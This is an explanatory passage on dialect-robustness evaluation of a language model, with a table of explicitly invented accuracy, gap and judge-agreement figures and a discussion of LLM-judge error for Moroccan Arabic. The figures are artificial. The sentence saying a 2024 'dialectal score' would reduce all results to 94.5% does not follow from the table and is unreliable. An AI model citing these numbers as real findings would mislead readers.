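The table below gives invented results for a model that answered 1,000 parallel questions in each of seven varieties. An LLM judge marked the answers. The ranges are 95% margins of error. The last two columns give kappa on a sample of answers that people also marked.

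| Variety | Accuracy | Signed gap to standard, in points | Judge with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, standard | 84% ± 2.3 | baseline | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| English, Nigerian | 83% ± 2.3 | +1 ± 2.2 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Arabic, standard | 76% ± 2.6 | baseline | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Arabic, Egyptian | 70% ± 2.8 | +6 ± 2.6 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Arabic, Moroccan | 62% ± 3.0 | +14 ± 3.0 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
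| Finnish, standard | 78% ± 2.6 | baseline | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Finnish, Savo | 79% ± 2.5 | −1 ± 2.2 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The summary scores go underneath, each with its weights:

- Level: 79.3% on average over the three standard varieties, weighted equally.
- Spread: a standard deviation of 3.4 points between the standard varieties, before correction for sampling error.
- Worst variety: Moroccan Arabic, 62%.
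- Average signed dialect gap: 5.0 points with the four dialects weighted equally, 3.3 with the three clusters weighted equally.

The evaluator should also state in a note who wrote the dialect text, why the test includes these varieties and not others, and how many replies they left out.

The dialectal score of 2024 would reduce all these results to 94.5%. The full table shows that the losses are all in Arabic, and the small gaps in English and Finnish may be sampling error. The low kappa for Moroccan Arabic suggests a problem with the judge, because people agree with one another there almost as well as they do elsewhere. Some of the 14-point gap may therefore come from the judge's marking errors.

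Suppose the evaluator had set a floor of 70% for every variety before the test. Egyptian Arabic scores exactly 70%, with a range from 67.2% to 72.8%, so only more questions can show whether it passes. Moroccan Arabic fails, since even the top of its range is 65%. More questions would not correct the judge's errors, so people should mark the Moroccan Arabic answers before the evaluator rejects the model.
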